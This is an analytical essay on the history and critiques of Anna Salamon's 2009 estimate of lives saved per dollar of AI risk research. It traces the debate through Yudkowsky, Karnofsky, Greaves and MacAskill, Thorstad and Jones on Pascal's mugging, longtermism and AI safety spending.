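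Yudkowsky hadn't seen Salamon's talk, and private_messaging had told him that the case for SIAI rested on a 1 in 2,000 chance. Before watching, he promised to renounce the argument on MIRI's behalf if it put the chance of Friendly AI saving the world no higher than that. He said he sometimes avoided dangers that small, but didn't start long-term projects on such odds. He then saw 7% on the slide and decided the argument wasn't a Pascal's wager. Sane people act on a 7% chance of a large payoff, he wrote, which is why they start internet companies.

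The 1 in 2,000 came from Kaas's comment in the 2011 thread, as private_messaging acknowledged, but it's the same estimate applied to a single year of SIAI's budget. Yudkowsky's answer was that when a large project either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar can only account for a tiny part of the probability, and that this doesn't make it a wager unless the whole project is a long shot. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* makes the same point about political campaigns and medical research, where most individual dollars and hours also change nothing. I wouldn't need an exotic theory to justify funding either of those, so the tiny effect of each dollar can't be what's wrong with Salamon's figure.

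Yudkowsky defended the calculation but doubted its inputs. The two 80% figures looked suspiciously moderate to him, as if someone had unconsciously chosen them to sound reasonable. He thought 80% was low for the chance of anyone ever building AI, and that a 20% chance of surviving an AI without safeguards was "quite an amazing bonanza". He also called the 30% arguably too low, because whoever solved the problem would probably owe something to MIRI. These changes would raise the estimate, but not by much. Setting all three inputs to 100% and leaving the remaining one at 40% gives about five times Salamon's figure.

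His larger complaint was about the figure of 7 billion lives, which he called "a stupidly low number". He thought the value of future galaxies far exceeds that of everyone now alive, so one should stop counting lives and instead count changes in the probability that things turn out OK. He did notice that Salamon had presented the 7 billion as a minimum, to which all future generations would be added.

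private_messaging objected to his defence of the 30%. It isn't enough for a solution to have something to do with MIRI. For the sum to work, humanity must survive if donors fund MIRI and die if they don't, and no donor could be 30% confident of having picked such an organisation. Even Thiel, the commenter noted, gave only a small fraction of his income.

This is a good reply to Yudkowsky, since a group can contribute to a solution that others would have found without it. It's less effective against Salamon, because her fourth input covers all current work. If ten equally good organisations shared both the 30% and the budget, each would have a 3% chance of being decisive at a tenth of the cost, and a dollar would still save eight lives. The donor's choice matters if some organisations are much better than others, which is very likely, but her calculation doesn't show which ones are better.

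private_messaging had a better argument in what the commenter called a "Pascal Scam". Someone claims a 50% chance that 10^30 people will die unless he gets a lot of money. His listeners don't believe the 50%, but they pay anyway because the stakes are so high. The speaker hasn't mentioned a small probability, yet the listeners are acting on one. Kaas's break-even test invites the same reasoning. A donor who gives because there's a 1 in 10,000 chance that Salamon's estimate is right is acting on a chance of about 1 in 130,000 that current work saves everyone, far below the 1 in 2,000 that Yudkowsky had promised to renounce. So Salamon's calculation isn't a Pascal's mugging for a donor who believes the 7%, but it comes close to one for a donor who thinks the 7% is almost certainly wrong and gives anyway.

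In August 2011, responding to Karnofsky's newly published essay (GiveWell 2011), Yudkowsky wrote that he had told other SIAI people "over and over" to stop using arguments from a small probability of a large impact. He thought that anyone who couldn't argue for a medium probability shouldn't bother, partly because multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number is a way to shut down debate. He still considered AI an emergency, and called any plan for the world's philanthropy stupid if it didn't spend $10 million a year on Friendly AI. He has also said that he regrets inventing the term "Pascal's mugging", because people now use it for the feeling of being mugged by any high-stakes appeal.

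### Kruel's quotation

In September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a blogger and frequent critic of MIRI, published a page of numbers about the institute. One entry was "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", followed by Anna Salamon's name. The line later came up on LessWrong in a discussion of overconfident claims by effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time).

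Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, complained that Kruel had left out important context, including Salamon's warning not to trust the calculation too much. Another defender called the line a misquotation. He or she argued that Salamon had estimated the value of making AI go well, and that MIRI studied only one way of doing that, so a dollar for MIRI wasn't the same as a dollar for the whole cause. The defender also considered Kruel unreliable on the subject because he had admitted to often mocking MIRI when serious criticism would have been better.

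A critic replied that attacking Kruel didn't answer his argument, and that the figure was on the slide as Salamon said it, so she meant to make the point and wasn't just mentioning it in passing. Others were ruder. One called the calculation "a travesty of a Fermi estimate", meaning a rough estimate with made-up inputs, and asked whether this was what people learned for $1,000 a day at the Center for Applied Rationality, which Salamon had co-founded and now ran. Another asked whether a dollar given to the Center saved 8^8 lives, which would be nearly 17 million.

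Kruel misquoted Salamon. She said "per $100 of funding" without naming a recipient, and in 2009 MIRI was still called SIAI. Her "current work" input isn't specific to SIAI either. Even Kaas's MIRI-funded paper described the figure as lives saved per dollar of AI risk research.

Kruel's claim is much closer to how people understood her. In her closing appeal at SIAI's conference, Salamon asked for money for SIAI, and both Rain and Vassar applied the figure to gifts to SIAI. In an earlier LessWrong thread, a reader who had found the video couldn't remember whether she meant donations to SIAI or to existential-risk reduction in general. Kruel could have accurately written that SIAI's supporters applied her figure to donations to SIAI, but he shouldn't have attributed the statement to her.

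### "Lower (though still high)"

Muehlhauser didn't defend the figure itself. He quoted Salamon's remark that the bargain seemed robust and wrote that he definitely disagreed, and that the estimate wasn't "anywhere near that robust". Someone asked whether this was MIRI's official position, since as far as they knew nobody had retracted the estimate. The reply was that MIRI had no official positions on research questions, only the opinions of individuals at a given time.

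Salamon then joined the discussion and agreed with Muehlhauser. She wrote that the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009. Her estimate of the impact of donations on AI risk was "lower (though still high)", and she would not say that a particular calculation was robust.

The defender who had called Kruel's line a misquotation counted this as a retraction, but it was only a partial one. Salamon withdrew the claim of robustness and lowered the estimate. She didn't say that the method was mistaken, that donations did little good, or which of the four inputs had changed. A reader asked for even a rough range, such as $1 to $50 per life. Her statement doesn't include one, and "still high" could describe either end. The estimate would have fallen by a factor of 8 at $1 per life and by a factor of 400 at $50, but even $50 is a twentieth of the upper figure for VillageReach.

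### Other figures that came down

Like Salamon, the philosopher Peter Singer published an overconfident figure in 2009. He said that one could save a life for $200, and many people repeated it. According to the LessWrong discussion in which Kruel's line came up, it was clear by 2011 that the number was far too low. Giving What We Can's figure of a few hundred dollars for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms, also turned out to be flawed. GiveWell put the Against Malaria Foundation at about $1,600 per life and correctly expected that figure to rise.

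GiveWell's VillageReach estimate was another example for Muehlhauser's side of the argument. GiveWell had written that the estimate made "so many conservative assumptions" that a cost of under $1,000 per life was a reasonable expectation. Like Salamon's remark about robustness, this treats the margin for error as a reason for confidence. Other people then built on the VillageReach figure. GiveWell itself criticised the website Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy, which calculated that lobbying for more foreign aid was 8 to 22 times as good an investment as VillageReach.

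These mistakes don't excuse Salamon's, but they suggest how large an error to expect. Going from $200 to $1,600 is a factor of eight, even for charities that deliver known treatments to people whose health researchers can measure. A guess about a technology that didn't exist yet could easily be wrong by far more. The corrections also widen the gap between aid and Salamon's figure, if saving a life through aid costs $1,600 instead of $1,000.

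The important difference is how people found the errors. Analysts could check an aid charity's figure against the cost and health data behind it, and they did so within a few years. Salamon's figure changed because she and her colleagues thought more about the problem, and they had no measurement they could use to decide how far to lower it. For donors who distrust cost-per-life figures altogether, GiveWell has offered a plainer one. Of every $1,000 given to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, about $900 reaches people living on roughly 65 cents a day, enough to double a family of four's consumption for a year. GiveWell admits it doesn't know how many lives this saves, if any.

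## Later appeals to very large expected values and their critics, 2012 to 2026

Few people have cited Salamon's figure since the argument over Kruel's page, even as a warning. Later critics had much bigger estimates to attack, and by then Karnofsky had already shifted the debate about SIAI from the size of the stakes to whether its plan would work.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained why GiveWell wasn't recommending SIAI. Supporters often told him that SIAI's goal was important enough to make it a good investment even if its arguments were weak and its chance of success tiny. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that Vassar and Yudkowsky rejected the argument too.

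Most of the essay concerns the plan. Karnofsky imagined a team with a formal argument, checked by 100 of the world's best-qualified people, that its AI is Friendly. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because the team would be betting the world on an untested theory. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. He argued that most software is a tool like Google Maps, which finds the best route and displays it. SIAI was preparing for agents, which carry out their own conclusions, and he considered those more dangerous.

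These doubts roughly correspond to Salamon's last two inputs. Reducing both to 10% gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64%, or about 45 million lives. At a total cost of $65 million, a life would still cost only $1.45, so doubts of this size aren't enough to defeat her estimate. Karnofsky's more damaging claim was that SIAI's work, if it affected the risk at all, would increase it, in which case a donation would do more harm the more lives were at stake.

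The essay also gives SIAI's 2009 budget as $541,080. At that rate of spending, the $65 million would have lasted 120 years, so that sum fits a whole field better than one institute.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2016 he made AI risk one of its main priorities and explained the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

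Few experts endorsed MIRI's arguments, and Karnofsky had once assumed that the rest probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to share. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he came to think that most researchers weren't interested. He expected them to ignore or pan *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, but it got a lot of praise. The AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling. None of the AI researchers he read used his argument about tools and agents. Progress in machine learning also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might not be able to see how either kind of system reached its conclusions.

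For some time, Karnofsky had thought that Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters, but none of his reasons for changing his mind involved a larger payoff. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he based the case for funding on the cause's importance, its neglect by other funders and a reasonable chance of making progress. He wrote that there was a "nontrivial probability" of transformative AI within 20 years, which Open Philanthropy later specified as at least 10% by 2036.

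This is a much better basis for a grant than a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. But the 10% is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance that it goes wrong or that a particular grant helps. Karnofsky could see from the lack of good counterarguments that nobody had ruled the problem out, but he still had to judge whether anyone could do something about it.

### Adding zeroes

Others cared more about the size of the payoff. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), Muehlhauser said Karnofsky's team was mostly investigating catastrophes that "knowably don't matter, according to where most of the value is". If most of the value is in the distant future, a disaster that humanity recovers from matters far less than one that ends it.

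The journalist Dylan Matthews heard a cruder version of the argument at an effective altruism conference at Google in 2015. People told him that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk was worth more than fighting poverty, because 10^52 people might exist in the future. Matthews objected that the same logic could defend just about anything. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), a blog post, reprints part of his article about the conference.

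The figure of 10^52 lives comes from Bostrom, who imagined humanity settling other solar systems and running human minds on computers. Bostrom wrote that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth 100 billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10^20 lives, but his inputs multiply to 10^30, so his result is too low by a factor of ten billion. Correcting it makes no difference to the argument, which is a reason to be uneasy about arguments on this scale.

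Matthews thought the probabilities were made up. He didn't believe anyone could tell whether donating $1,000 to MIRI would reduce the risk by 10^-17, which would save 10^35 lives, or by something like 10^-66, which would save almost nobody.

Scott Alexander, in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), replied that we can tell, because "nothing is ever 10^-66". He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air. A meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, and a newspaper shows that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that he has won the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander put the odds of all this at about 10^-65, ten times the chance of success Matthews was prepared to give a donation. He also pointed out that the argument from future lives applies to asteroid strikes, which have a known probability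 far above 10^-66.

Alexander is right that 10^-66 is absurd as the probability of an event. But a donor needs to know the difference between the chance that the money prevents extinction and the chance that it causes it. That difference can be arbitrarily small, or even negative, as Karnofsky thought it was for SIAI.

Alexander added that the AI risk movement didn't depend on such arguments or use them often, and *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* also points out that MIRI had disowned them years earlier. But Matthews was quoting people he had met, and Karnofsky had heard the same argument from SIAI's supporters, so the leaders' rejection of it evidently hadn't stopped others from using it.

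### A trillion lives for $100

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the most careful version of the calculation in *The case for strong longtermism*. They go further than ordinary longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today.

They assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. On these assumptions, $1 billion reduces the risk by one in 100,000, and each $100 reduces it by one in a trillion. They then multiply this reduction by three estimates of how many people will live in the future. The first row below instead multiplies it by Salamon's 7 billion people.

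| People counted | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|
| 7 billion (alive in 2009) | 0.007 |
| 10^14 (humanity stays on Earth for a million years) | 100 |
| 10^18 (low estimate) | 1 million |
| 10^24 (main estimate) | 1 trillion |

Greaves and MacAskill compare these results with bed nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100, or one for every $4,000. If only people alive today count, bed nets are more than three times as cost-effective as AI safety. On the main estimate, AI safety is 40 trillion times as cost-effective as bed nets.

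Salamon's estimate of 800 lives per $100 is far below Greaves and MacAskill's trillion, but only because they count so many more people. She was far more optimistic about what money can do. At eight lives per dollar, about $8,750 would buy the reduction in risk for which they allow $1 billion.

An earlier version of their paper shows how much depends on that choice. According to *Against longtermism*, a critical essay that quotes it, that version assumed the same risk reduction but only 10^15 future lives, so a $10,000 gift was estimated to save 100,000 people. That is ten lives per dollar, close to Salamon's eight, though the two calculations share almost no inputs. The estimate in the later version was a billion times higher, without any new evidence about AI safety.

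Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for their AI figures. They also test much more pessimistic assumptions, with 10^14 future people, a 0.001% risk, and $1 billion of spending that removes only 0.001% of that risk. On these assumptions, $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bed nets. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, but accept that the matter is contentious.

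Like Salamon's figure, theirs is an average over a large programme. The spending they consider is about a thousand times MIRI's annual budget, which GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put at about $1 million. Their AI calculation also has no separate term for money that makes things worse.

### Surviving one century at a time

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that calculations like these neglect the risks that remain after the present one. If every century has a 10% risk of extinction, getting through the present danger secures an expected 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 centuries. At 10 billion people per century, that is 100 billion lives. The smallest future in Greaves and MacAskill's paper has 10,000 centuries. Using 10 centuries instead reduces the value of $100 from 100 lives to 0.1, which is only four times as good as bed nets.

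The gain from removing 1% of this century's risk is 100 million lives whether the risk per century is 10% or 50%, because a higher risk also means a shorter future to protect. Believing that the risk is higher therefore doesn't make the argument succeed.

To recover an estimate of trillions of lives, a longtermist has to claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. Philosophers call this claim the time of perils hypothesis. A safe AI might make it true by helping to remove the other risks. Thorstad doesn't find the hypothesis very plausible to begin with, and thinks its supporters haven't given enough evidence for it.

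He also objects that these estimates don't adequately account for how populations grow and shrink. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, conclude that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. None of this affects Salamon's calculation, because she counted only people who were already alive.

### Refusing to gamble

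Someone who accepts every number might still not want to act on a tiny probability. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. In their example, one option saves 1,000 people for certain and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one when they could have saved 1,000 people. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always favours such gambles when the prize is big enough.

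The alternatives are also hard to accept. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas, who start with a guaranteed benefit and then offer a series of gambles, each with a very slightly lower chance of success than the one before but a much better prize. Anyone who accepts every trade is left with an extremely small chance of an enormous payoff, while anyone who stops must, at some step, turn down an arbitrarily large improvement in the prize to avoid an arbitrarily small drop in probability.

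Ignoring all probabilities below some cut-off doesn't solve this. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* gives the example of a 1 in 100 risk of extinction per century, which is the same as a 1 in 5.2 billion risk per minute. If the cut-off were between the two, we would act on the risk when it was described per century and ignore it when it was described per minute.

Greaves and MacAskill also question whether the probabilities are that small. Cyclists wear helmets against a risk of death of about one in a million per 35 miles, and spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than one in a million. The case is less clear for a single donor, since $10,000 would reduce the risk by only one in ten billion. At Salamon's rate, the same gift would reduce it by about one in 90,000, so a donor who believed her figure would have much less reason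 to worry that the probability was too small to act on.

Comparisons like Kaas's, with political campaigns and medical research, are also open to dispute. In the forum discussion *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, one commenter objects that voters help to keep democracy working even when they don't change the result, and that a cancer researcher has a decent chance of a breakthrough. A donation to AI safety has no obvious equivalent to the voters' contribution to democracy, so it depends on having a decent chance of a breakthrough.

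### Counting only the living

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones addresses the question without counting future people or relying on tiny probabilities. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies are willing to spend to save one life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

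In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction from AI, arriving in ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, such as risks from 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. In about a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

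But the baseline inputs don't seem to justify that much spending. Spending a year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and remove a quarter of the 1% risk, a reduction worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life. Even the first dollars, which do the most good in the model, would each return about 40 cents in benefits. Jones appears to weigh ten years of spending against one year of lost consumption, and the simulations use the same equation. The conclusion could still be right if the risk is higher. At a 5% risk, one of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that he cites, the same spending would reduce risk by an amount worth $125,000 per person.

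Jones addresses two weaknesses of Salamon's estimate by giving a range of results and modeling how each extra dollar achieves less than the last. He doesn't address possible harm, since in his model more spending can never increase the risk. He also has to guess how well the spending works, as she did with her 30%.

The forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* argues that AI safety probably can't be a top priority for people who give no weight to future generations. Greaves and MacAskill's inputs suggest that this depends on who is paying. Applied to a present population of 7 billion, they give a cost of about $14,000 per life saved. A donor who counts only those people should instead buy bed nets, which save a life for $4,000. The US government, counting only Americans, would pay about $300,000 per life saved, still far below the $10 million its agencies accept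 for other safety measures.
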